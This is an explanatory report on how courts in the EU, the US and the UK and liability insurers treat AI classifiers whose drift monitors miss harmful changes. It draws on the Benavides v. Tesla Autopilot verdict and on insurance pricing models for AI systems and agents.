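German law goes further by also letting courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). If the patient sues only the maker, the court could therefore order the hospital to produce its monitoring logs, subject to protections for confidential information. A refusal by the hospital could lead to penalties but not to a presumption that the classifier was defective. A defendant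 may have to compile existing information into a new document.

Courts also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. This helps the patient much less than someone whose phone charger explodes, because a monitor that misses a change looks exactly like one that has no change to detect. Another rule is more promising for the patient. It applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulties, for example because of technical complexity, but shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume whichever of the two is too difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

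Causation can still be difficult, because the classifier overlooked some collapsed lungs even with the old machine. If every patient it would have overlooked before the change is still overlooked afterwards, the chance that the change explains a particular miss is

1 − (rate before)/(rate after) = 1 − 8%/30% = 73%

If the rate had risen from 8% to only 14%, there would be a 43% chance that the change was the cause, and a patient who had to show that this was more likely than not would fail. The chance exceeds one half only if the rate more than doubles. This calculation matters less if the patient can show that the classifier was already defective at 8%.

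Someone who sues over a monitor's failure to warn must prove that an alarm would have come in time and that someone would have acted on it. At a hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day, a drift test that needs 500 images takes ten days to produce a result. Even an excellent monitor of this kind could not have helped a patient whose X-ray was taken two days after a new X-ray machine arrived, so that patient would do better to sue over the classifier.

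The patient's rights also depend on whether the country has passed the necessary law. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to do so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had prepared drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of Lithuania's act. Germany published its law on 27 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

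A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient may have to sue under the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Monitoring duties under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, tells providers of high-risk systems what they must do but doesn't give injured people a right to compensation. Three of its articles are particularly relevant to monitors:

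- Article 9 requires a risk-management process that continues throughout the system's life and takes account of what monitoring reveals.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and faults in the system's surroundings. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions.
- Article 72 requires a written plan for post-market monitoring, under which the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use.

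Organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it according to the instructions and report serious risks to the provider. None of these articles sets a maximum miss rate, so a monitor that runs exactly as planned can miss a harmful change without putting the provider in breach. However, a plan that ignored equipment changes would be easier to criticise.

The 2026 Omnibus postponed these duties. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, they apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, so the patient hurt in June 2027 could not rely on them. But EU medical device rules already require makers to collect data on their devices after sale. Breaking a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm also creates a presumption of defect. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval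 law, so most of the AI Act's duties don't apply to them directly.

The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that a party such as a hospital was at fault. Jahangir discusses the gaps this left with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

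Italy has filled part of the gap with a decree in force since 30 September 2026. Courts can now order a party to disclose an AI system's logs, risk-management documents and information on human oversight. If a party withholds documents required by the AI Act without good reason, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the Act was breached, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. This presumption will have little effect on most high-risk systems until the Act's postponed duties begin. Certified compliance with the Act isn't a complete defence.

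### Negligence and product defect in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. A patient could claim that the classifier's design was defective, that the maker failed to warn about its limits, or that the maker or hospital was negligent, taking less care than a reasonable organisation would have. The strictest form of federal approval for medical devices blocks many state claims against the maker, but most AI devices have reached the market through a lighter review.

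The best-known verdict on a system that detected a hazard but did not warn in time is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He was pressing the accelerator, which had raised the speed to 62 mph, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

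According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed a visual alert. At 62 mph, the car travels roughly 46 metres in that time but needs about 77 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s², so even a driver who reacted instantly could not have stopped in time.

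Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* lists three alleged design defects:

- After locking out an inattentive driver, the car let him restart Autopilot at once by shifting into park and back into drive.
- Tesla designed Autopilot for divided highways with limited access, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.
- The car neither warned the driver nor braked after detecting obstacles.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* says the judge considered the two theories about the lockout and the permitted roads strong enough for a jury. The claim about warnings also went to trial. The owner's manual contained clear warnings, but one theory was that they were "inadequate due to their inaccessibility" (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025)). A maker that describes its detector's weaknesses only deep in a technical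 file could face the same argument.

McGee admitted that he had not been watching the road, and the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted even without Autopilot. The judge nevertheless held that McGee was not automatically the only person responsible, partly because McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision, Claims Journal reported.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports an award of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Under the EU directive, a maker in Tesla's position could owe the victims full compensation, because the driver's fault would not reduce their claim.

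The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side says the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot's defects and misleading claims about its safety led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the appeal court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

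Even if the verdict survives, it won't establish that a missed warning is a defect. The plaintiffs also relied on the lockout, the permitted roads and Tesla's marketing, so it's hard to tell how much the missing alert mattered.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the patient might not be able to use product liability law. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity" (Marks & Clerk, *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law*, 2026), and a classifier supplied over the internet may be neither. The patient would then have to prove negligence. Northern Ireland is different because it has to implement the EU directive.

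The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed in October 2026 to extend product liability law to software and AI systems. It also suggested that when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, the defendant should have to choose between accepting the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, and trying to rebut a presumption of defect (Mondaq, *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, 2026). A maker with good monitoring records would presumably try to rebut the presumption. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the final report.

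Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. They can lose that protection if the car issues a request to take over and they don't do so in time. Suppose a garage replaces the car's camera and the perception model starts to miss pedestrians. If the monitor raises no alarm, the car issues no request, and the person stays protected.

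The 2024 Act makes an authorised company responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. The car must drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver, so the regulator doesn't have to find a fault in a particular detector. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives information that is false or misleading, and this could include test results on what the monitor misses. A separate 2018 law makes the car's insurer compensate the victim first and then lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove why the monitor failed, but the insurer may have to. Much of the 2024 Act still depends on detailed regulations.

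### Logs and alarms as evidence

Monitoring records can help either side in a lawsuit. Tesla's driver monitor had recorded 23 lockouts in the three months McGee owned the car, including one on the fatal drive. This supported Tesla's argument that he was reckless, but it also showed that Tesla had recorded repeated misuse without significantly restricting his access to Autopilot. An expert for the plaintiffs said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

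The case also shows the risk of failing to produce records. Tesla said it could not recover certain Autopilot data from the car. The plaintiffs obtained the data with help from a hacker, and jurors saw that the car had registered the hazard, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla's Missing Autopilot Data Showed It Detected A Hazard Before Fatal Crash*. Companies also use such data in their own defence. After a later fatal crash in Texas, a Tesla executive cited vehicle data to argue that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator.

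In the hospital example, the log shows that the monitor ran every week and that staff did not ignore any alarms. It also shows that the score rose from 0.2 to 0.7 over three months. If nobody looked at the scores, the patient's lawyer will ask why not. The maker will have to explain why it set the threshold at 0.8. Records showing that it tested several values against known equipment changes before choosing 0.8 would help its case. It would look bad if the maker had raised the threshold from 0.6 because customers complained about alarms, although too many false alarms can be a good reason to raise a threshold.

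An ignored alarm doesn't prove carelessness, because a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. A court that sees only the alarm before an injury will overestimate how informative it was. Hospitals should therefore record every alarm, what staff checked and why they dismissed it. OpenAI's staff made a comparable decision in June 2026, when they responded to an alarm by advising that a test could continue. A claimant could use a record of such a decision to show what the company knew.

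A company might decide that it is safer to record less, because the EU directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant has. If a company never logged its monitor's scores, it has no scores to disclose, and the presumption against companies that withhold evidence may not apply. The AI Act's duty to log events in high-risk systems will narrow this gap once it applies. In the meantime, a company with few records will also find it harder to rebut a presumption of defect.

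In American federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. But under the European Union's directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective considers, among other circumstances, any recall or other safety intervention. A European maker that lowers the threshold after the patient's injury may therefore help the patient's case, but leaving it at 0.8 would put other patients at risk and could lead to more claims.

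### Do published limits make a miss foreseeable?

The patient could argue that everyone in the field knew that monitors miss changes. Kore and colleagues, for instance, showed in 2024 that drift detection on chest X-rays depends heavily on sample size. American courts hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, so a maker could hardly claim that a miss was unforeseeable. A hospital without machine-learning staff has a somewhat better excuse, unless the maker told it that monitors miss changes.

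But negligence also requires that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution. A 1947 American decision expressed this as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new X-ray machine seriously degrades the classifier, and that this would cause $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000. Testing the classifier on images from the new machine for $10,000 is clearly worthwhile if it would reveal the problem. A second monitor that costs $300,000 and would prevent half the harm is not, because it would save only $100,000 on average. The published limits therefore support a claim that the hospital should have tested the classifier, but not necessarily that it should have bought a better monitor.

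The defendants may reply that they used the best monitor available, or the one in common use. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

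A manufacturer has a stronger defence when no better design existed. Many American states require a claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. Under the new EU directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists or appears later. Manufacturers also have a defence if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the same defence under the 1985 directive depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on industry practice. Under the new directive, the relevant period includes the time when the manufacturer still controls the product through updates.

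That makes the defence hard to use for a change of equipment, because published research on such changes is evidence that the weakness could have been discovered. A maker whose classifier missed signs of COVID-19 in its first patients would have had a better case, because nobody could have tested for the disease before it appeared. The defence also varies by country. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The Law Commission proposes to keep the British version.

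The hospital in the example knew that it had replaced the X-ray machine, so the patient's strongest argument is that the maker could have required a new test after any such change. This argument doesn't depend on how good drift monitors are. A warning in the installation checklist would have worked even though the monitor's score never reached 0.8.

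## How insurers price, limit and exclude the risk

A company that may owe damages for a missed warning can buy liability insurance. Insurers normally set premiums from years of past claims, but machine learning systems have produced few claims so far, and a model that performs well when a policy starts may be much worse by the time it ends. Insurers respond through both the price and the policy's terms, which determine how much of the risk they accept.

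### Pricing the worst years

*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) presents a model for pricing insurance on classifiers that sort cases into two groups, such as mammograms with and without signs of cancer. The model combines the classifier's error rates with estimates of what each kind of error costs, so it doesn't require a history of claims against AI systems.

An insurer has to hold enough money for a bad year as well as an average one. The model therefore uses **tail risk**, measured by CVaR, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If an insurer ranks 1,000 possible years by their losses, the CVaR is the average of the worst 50. The premium is

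(1 + μ) · expected payout + r · (CVaR of the payout − expected payout)

where μ covers administration and profit, and r is the yearly cost of holding capital for bad years. With μ = 15% and r = 6%, a policy with an expected payout of $100,000 and a CVaR of $500,000 costs $115,000 + $24,000 = $139,000.

### How drift affects the length of a contract

The insurer sets the premium at the start of the contract, but the classifier gets worse during it, so tail risk rises above the level used to set the premium. In Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki's model, renewing the contract returns the risk to its original level at a cost C. This includes the cost of retraining the classifier, because renewal alone would not improve it.

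Suppose the excess risk costs nothing at first, and its yearly cost then grows by s each year. Over a contract of T years, it adds up to sT²/2. Adding the renewal cost and dividing by T gives an average yearly cost of

C/T + sT/2

The first term of the sum grows as contracts get shorter, while the second grows as they get longer. The sum is lowest at T = √(2C/s). With C = $50,000 and s = $400,000 per year squared, the best contract length is √0.25 = 0.5 years, or six months.

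| Contract length | Renewals, per year | Excess risk, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $600,000 | $17,000 | $617,000 |
| 3 months | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 6 months | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 12 months | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

A contract half or twice the best length costs only 25% more than one of the best length, so a moderate error in s adds little to the cost. But the excess-risk cost covers only what the insured company pays to hold capital against its own losses, not the insurer's extra claims or the harm to patients, so an insurer or a hospital might reasonably want a shorter contract.

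The formula also assumes that drift is gradual. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki state that conditions must not change abruptly during a contract, but a new X-ray machine can cause an abrupt change. Suppose a hospital installs one a month into a six-month contract, and the cost of the excess risk jumps to $2.4 million a year. If nobody notices, the excess risk costs $1 million over the remaining five months, compared with the $50,000 the formula allowed for the whole contract.

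If such jumps arrive at random, once every two years on average, and each lasts until the next renewal, they add 0.5 × $2.4 million = $1.2 million to s, and the best contract length falls from six months to three. A monitor that caught every jump immediately, followed by immediate retraining, would bring it back to about six months. One that missed 60% of the jumps would bring it only to about three and a half months. The insurer would need to know how often jumps occur, the same unknown frequency that made the risk estimates above so uncertain.

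The model also covers only one kind of drift, in which the share of cases flagged stays constant but the classifier gets worse at choosing which ones to flag. In practice, a new machine could lower every patient's score, so a fixed threshold would flag far fewer people.

### The mammography case study

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki applied the model to two hypothetical mammography services. One screens 50,000 women a year, of whom 0.8% have cancer. The other examines 6,000 women with symptoms or abnormal results, of whom 15% have cancer. The researchers compared three ways to choose the classifier's threshold.

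| Threshold chosen for | Screening: flagged | Cancers found | Extra tail risk | Diagnostic: flagged | Cancers found | Extra tail risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tail risk | 15.9% | 67% | none | 71.0% | 98% | none |
| Lowest average loss | 0.8% | 16% | 51% | 36.8% | 86% | 74% |
| Highest accuracy | 0.01% | 1% | 77% | 11.85% | 61% | 297% |

Accuracy is a poor target for screening because a classifier that labels every woman healthy is right 99.2% of the time but detects no cancers. But the threshold with the lowest tail risk produces about 7,700 false positives a year in the screening service, each costing $1,191 in further tests.

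An insurer that requires this threshold can therefore make a customer worse off. When savings on capital are included, the screening service that had minimised its average loss would lose the equivalent of 4.2% of its tail risk by buying the policy, while the diagnostic service that had maximised accuracy would gain 105.3%. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki recommend flexible thresholds for customers like the screening service.

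They modelled drift at two speeds, with the measure of the classifier's quality falling at a rate of 10% or 60% a year, and assumed that renewal costs 5% of the initial tail risk.

| Best time to renew | Screening | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 25.4 months | 32.0 months |
| Fast drift | 11.5 months | 25.4 months |
| Slow drift, threshold readjusted during the contract | almost unchanged | 46.5 months |
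| Fast drift, threshold readjusted during the contract | almost unchanged | never |

The diagnostic classifier keeps getting worse and less safe, and only retraining restores it. Renewal is still never worth its cost, because readjusting the threshold limits the extra losses, probably by flagging even more than the original 71% of women.

The policy in the case study pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. From the published figures, the screening service would pay a premium of about $1.3 million and receive about $1.1 million in an average year. In the worst 5% of years, claims against it would average roughly $13 million, and it would have to pay about $10 million of that itself. Most of the calculated benefit comes from lower capital requirements, but no capital rule for AI liability exists, and the case study's capital figures come from bank regulation. A company without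 capital requirements would have less reason to buy the policy.

The claim costs are also assumptions. The researchers built 1,000 scenarios from malpractice records and assumed that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. If patients found it easier to sue over software than over a radiologist's mistake, that share could be much higher.

### What exclusions remove

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was **silent cover**, meaning that the policies cover AI losses because they do not mention them. Insurers have started to add AI exclusions, and regulators have approved over 80% of the exclusion forms filed in the United States.

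The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. All three concern generative AI, which ISO defines as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a wider exclusion. In the hospital example from the previous section, a classifier that ranks chest X-rays got worse after the hospital replaced its X-ray machine, and a patient came to harm.

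| Exclusion | What it removes | Does it reach the X-ray classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) from generative AI, under general liability policies | Probably not |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury from generative AI | No, because the patient suffered a bodily injury |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage from generative AI, under separate policies for products and completed work | Probably not |
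| W. R. Berkley | Claims connected with any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI, under policies for directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties | Yes, if the claim falls under one of those policies |

An insurer could argue that a priority ranking is a "response", but American courts usually read an ambiguous exclusion against the insurer that wrote it, and most people would not call a ranking generative AI. The insurer's argument would be stronger if the product also drafted the radiologist's report. Berkley's definition of AI includes systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it covers an ordinary classifier whether or not its data have drifted.

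The ISO forms are a much bigger problem for agents built on language models, because such agents clearly create content. Trout and colleagues point out that the definition puts a system that writes text and waits for the next request in the same category as one that moves money on its own, although their risks differ greatly.

Coverage can depend more on the type of policy than on its AI wording. General liability policies often exclude professional services, so one with no AI exclusion may still not cover a patient's injury, and the hospital would probably rely on its malpractice policy instead. A buyer therefore has to check each policy separately.

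### Cover for poor performance

**Affirmative cover** expressly includes AI losses. One kind pays when a model underperforms. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, launched the first major product of this type in 2018. It covers an AI provider's costs if a model falls short of the performance the provider promised its customers. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, began with similar warranties. In 2025 it launched a liability policy through Lloyd's of London that can also pay when a model falls below its tested performance.

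A performance policy needs a measure of performance, a threshold that triggers payment, and a test before coverage starts. Suppose the maker of the X-ray classifier promises that it will miss no more than 15% of collapsed lungs in any quarter, and the insurer pays $500,000 if it misses more. Tests on held-out images give a miss rate of 8%. At that rate, with 100 collapsed lungs a quarter, the chance of more than 15 misses is about 0.6%, so the expected payout is about $2,900 a quarter.

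This price is right only if next quarter's images resemble the test images. After the change of X-ray machine, the true miss rate is 30%, and the insurer will almost certainly have to pay. A 2% chance of such a change in any quarter adds about $10,000 to the expected payout, more than three times the $2,900 calculated from the tests. Testing more images from the old machine would make only the $2,900 estimate more precise.

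The insurer can handle drift in several ways:

- It can charge for drift, in which case it needs an estimate of how often harmful changes occur.
- It can limit cover to data like those in the test. The two sides may then argue about whether the data changed, and a drift detector's score could decide who pays.
- It can require a new test after any planned change, such as a new machine. This deals well with changes that the hospital knows about.

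A trigger based on the measured miss rate is the clearest for the buyer because the cause of the errors doesn't matter, but it requires correct labels. Radiologists eventually read every chest X-ray, so the hospital would know its quarterly miss rate fairly soon. Missed cancers may take a year or more to be discovered, and the policy could have ended by then.

Performance cover also may not pay for the patient's injury. A policy that refunds a licence fee or pays a fixed sum compensates the business that bought or sold the model, so the patient's claim needs liability cover. Trout and colleagues expect performance guarantees to become a smaller share of the market. Current standalone AI policies cover losses from problems such as false outputs and data leaks, with limits of up to $50 million.

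### Monitoring as a condition of cover

A classifier's threshold is a single setting, so an insurer can require a particular value and check it. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki suggest a signed record of the settings, logs of every score and the threshold applied to it, and audits periodically and after a claim. The insurer could then refuse to pay for any decision made at a different threshold. They also propose early renewal if the classifier's quality falls below an agreed level.

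The same terms could cover a drift monitor. A policy might require the hospital to run a weekly test with an alarm threshold of 0.8 and to investigate every alarm within two days. These duties are easy to verify, but they don't ensure that the monitor works. In the example, the score peaked at 0.7, so the hospital could have met every condition while its classifier missed 30% of collapsed lungs. Requiring a retest after any equipment change would have been much more useful.

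For AI agents, Trout and colleagues recommend technical tests about every three months and a full audit every year. Each audit would have two rounds, with time between them for customers to fix problems. Later, the companies that supply the underlying models could send insurers data directly, such as which model version a customer runs and how often safety filters block its requests.

A company's statements in its insurance application can also determine whether it gets paid. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication, an extra login check, when it used the check only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which left the company without cover for a ransomware attack.

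A hospital that tells its insurer "we continuously monitor our AI systems for drift" risks a dispute over the wording. The insurer may argue that a weekly test is not continuous, or that a monitor unable to detect the switch to a new X-ray machine does not monitor drift. It is safer to describe the test, how often it runs, its sample size and threshold, and the kinds of change it tends to miss.

If the policy makes such a statement a **warranty**, the hospital has promised that it is true, and in some places even a minor breach can end the cover. Britain's Insurance Act 2015 is milder. An insurer can't use a general clause to turn every answer into a warranty, and a breach normally only suspends cover until the customer corrects it. For many terms meant to reduce risk, the insurer also can't rely on a breach that could not have made the actual loss more likely. If the hospital skipped one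 weekly test in May, it could argue that the score would have stayed below 0.8 anyway and nobody would have received an alarm. American rules vary by state.

### When a slow failure becomes a claim

Professional liability policies are usually **claims-made**, meaning they cover claims first made during the policy year, often only if the mistake behind the claim happened after a stated retroactive date. The date of the mistake is clear when a surgeon operates on the wrong knee, but open to argument when a classifier gets worse over several months.

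Suppose the patient sues the classifier's maker in February 2028. The maker has changed insurers, and its 2028 policy has a retroactive date of 1 April 2027.

| Possible date of the mistake | What happened | Covered by the 2028 policy? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The maker sold the monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.8 | No |
| March 2027 | The hospital replaced its X-ray machine, and the maker sent no update | No |
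| April to June 2027 | The score climbed, and the maker did nothing | Yes |
| June 2027 | The classifier ranked the patient's X-ray as routine | Yes |

Monitoring data can narrow down when the images changed, but a drift test that needs ten days of images can't give an exact date. The data also can't establish which of these events legally counts as the mistake. The maker could avoid much of the argument by negotiating a retroactive date that falls before the product's first sale.

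The log can also give the insurer a reason to refuse a claim. Insurers usually ask applicants whether they know of anything that might lead to a claim. If an employee had seen the score climb to 0.7 before the maker applied for the 2028 policy, and the maker had not disclosed it, the insurer might refuse to pay. Many policies let customers report such circumstances early, and a later claim is then treated as made under the policy in force when they reported. A drift score alone may be too vague, so a useful report would name the hospital, the machine, the dates and the patients who may have been affected.

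An occurrence policy, the usual form for general liability, covers injuries that happen during the policy year even if the claim comes later. The patient's injury in June 2027 would fall under the 2027 policy, so the date the drift began would matter less.

Another dispute is over how many claims there are. Policies often treat claims that arise from related errors as a single claim. Suppose 40 patients each win $100,000, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for each claim, with a yearly maximum of $3 million. The insurer pays $2 million if these count as 40 separate claims and $1 million if they count as one. If each patient wins only $50,000, the insurer pays nothing on separate claims but still pays $1 million on a combined claim.

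After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Insurers usually decide whether losses belong to the same event by how close they are in time and place, but Trout and colleagues note that this works poorly for software. They suggest that AI insurance policies state when related losses count as one, for example when one bad dataset causes similar errors.

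### One cause, many claims

Insurers can usually reduce uncertainty by selling more policies. If 10,000 hospitals each have a small, independent chance of a large loss, the average loss per hospital will be fairly steady from year to year. This doesn't work for **accumulation risk**, where one cause produces many losses at once.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, include a simple formula for the problem. Let q be the yearly chance of a failure that affects every customer. As the number of customers grows, the standard deviation of the average loss does not fall to zero but approaches

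√(q(1 − q)) · (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)

Suppose q, the chance of a shared failure in any year, is 1%, and the average loss per customer is $1,000 in a normal year and $100,000 in a year with a shared failure. The expected loss per customer is $1,990, but the standard deviation of the average loss stays at about $9,850 however many policies the insurer sells. An insurer with 10,000 customers would pay about $10 million in a normal year and $1 billion in a year with a shared failure.

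Classifiers and monitors can both create this risk. If a supplier sends the same faulty update to 200 hospitals, each hospital's monitor may miss the same change. The Waymo software release that made cars drive past stopped school buses reached most of a fleet within weeks. The supply of language models is even more concentrated. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that agents use.

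A flaw at one of these companies might not affect every customer, because suppliers offer several families of models, many businesses keep a backup from a rival, and frequent updates can remove a weakness before anyone exploits it. So far such flaws have caused no catastrophic insured loss. Interacting agents could also spread errors to one another. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most 50 people worldwide study this problem full time.

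Insurers currently control accumulation risk with low limits and by excluding failures of the underlying model. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, the cause may be the underlying model, the customer's instructions or a badly configured tool. Without logs that distinguish these causes, the insurer and the customer will argue over whether the exclusion applies. The exclusion also removes cover for the failures that customers are least able to prevent.

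Trout and colleagues want insurers to track which models and cloud services their customers depend on, and to estimate losses from specific disasters, as they already do for hurricanes. They also propose circuit breakers that would slow or isolate groups of agents when their behaviour becomes abnormal, much as stock exchanges halt trading. The breakers would depend on anomaly detectors, so a false alarm could interrupt thousands of businesses at once. For losses too large for private insurers, their proposals include government support, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, and a fund shared by the AI developers.

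### Pricing without past claims

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can't wait for a long record of AI claims, because the record would be out of date before it was large enough to use. They propose a premium built from current technical tests:

premium = (severity × probability × usage × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin)

Suppose an agent handles 500,000 tasks a year, tests suggest it makes a costly error in 1 task in 10,000, and each such error costs $20,000. The expected annual loss is $1 million. After a 10% discount for good safeguards, a 20% surcharge for a risky sector, a 10% surcharge for accumulation and a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the premium is $1.32 million.

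The formula is a sketch, and its treatment of accumulation is its weakest part. In the example of the 10,000 customers, a shared failure costs about 50 times the expected loss, which a 10% surcharge on the average loss would not cover. An insurer has to hold enough capital for a year when that happens or limit its exposure.

Some of the people behind the proposal stand to profit from it. Its lead author and three others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and certification for AI agents. Other contributors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, universities and AI developers. The report says that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of its claims. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki list only university posts, as do Xu and colleagues.

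Xu and colleagues propose a more detailed method, which prices each task from the customer's circumstances and the agent's **trace**, its record of actions. The method scores each action by how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect and other features. The expected claim is then

p · v · (1 − ρ) · average of min(max(S − D, 0), M)

where p is the chance of a loss, v is how clearly the agent caused it, ρ is the share the customer bears, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and M is the limit. For a possible $60,000 database loss with p = 2%, v = 0.8, ρ = 10%, D = $10,000 and M = $40,000, the expected claim is $576.

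On 25,000 simulated tasks, this reduced the average pricing error to $569, from $17,700 under a flat price for every customer of a product. The flat price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. Those customers would tend to leave, which would raise the price for those who remained.

However, the researchers wrote the rules that determined the simulated losses, and the prices used much of the same information. The small error therefore shows the trace would be valuable if the rules were right. An expert accepted 295 of 300 loss labels without changes, but Xu and colleagues concede that this does not confirm the dollar amounts, which come from scenarios and public incidents rather than settled claims. They also limit the method to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions, because an agent that can do anything has no comparable history.

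Reducing the worst losses required someone to review risky actions before the agent carried them out, because better prices alone did not reduce them. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, targeted review cut the estimated tail risk by 72%. It protected as well as a panel of AI reviewers did, while checking 18.8% of tasks compared with the panel's 51.3%.

### Can monitoring replace a loss history?

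The case for replacing loss history with monitoring depends on how well the monitor predicts losses. Xu and colleagues' risk score separated failed from successful coding runs with an AUROC of only 0.637, and a trained neural network reached 0.676. Signals this weak might help an insurer compare large groups of tasks, but they are a poor basis for judging a single task.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 classifiers, and 100 of them undergo a harmful shift during the year. Their monitors miss 60% of these shifts and raise a false alarm on 5% of the other classifiers.

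| | Harmful shift | No harmful shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| No alarm | 60 | 855 | 915 |

A classifier with no alarms during the year has a 6.6% chance of having suffered a harmful shift, compared with 10% for all classifiers. If each harmful shift leads to $1 million in claims, the expected loss falls from $100,000 to about $66,000. A year without alarms therefore justifies a discount of about a third, but it is far from proof that the classifier is safe. Prompt retraining after the 40 correct alarms would also prevent some losses.

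An insurer can calculate a discount for customers whose monitors rarely raise alarms only if it knows how common harmful shifts are and how many the monitors miss. Both figures have to come from confirmed failures, including those that raised no alarm. Customers would also have a reason to raise their alarm thresholds to get the discount, so the insurer has to control the threshold or test the monitor.

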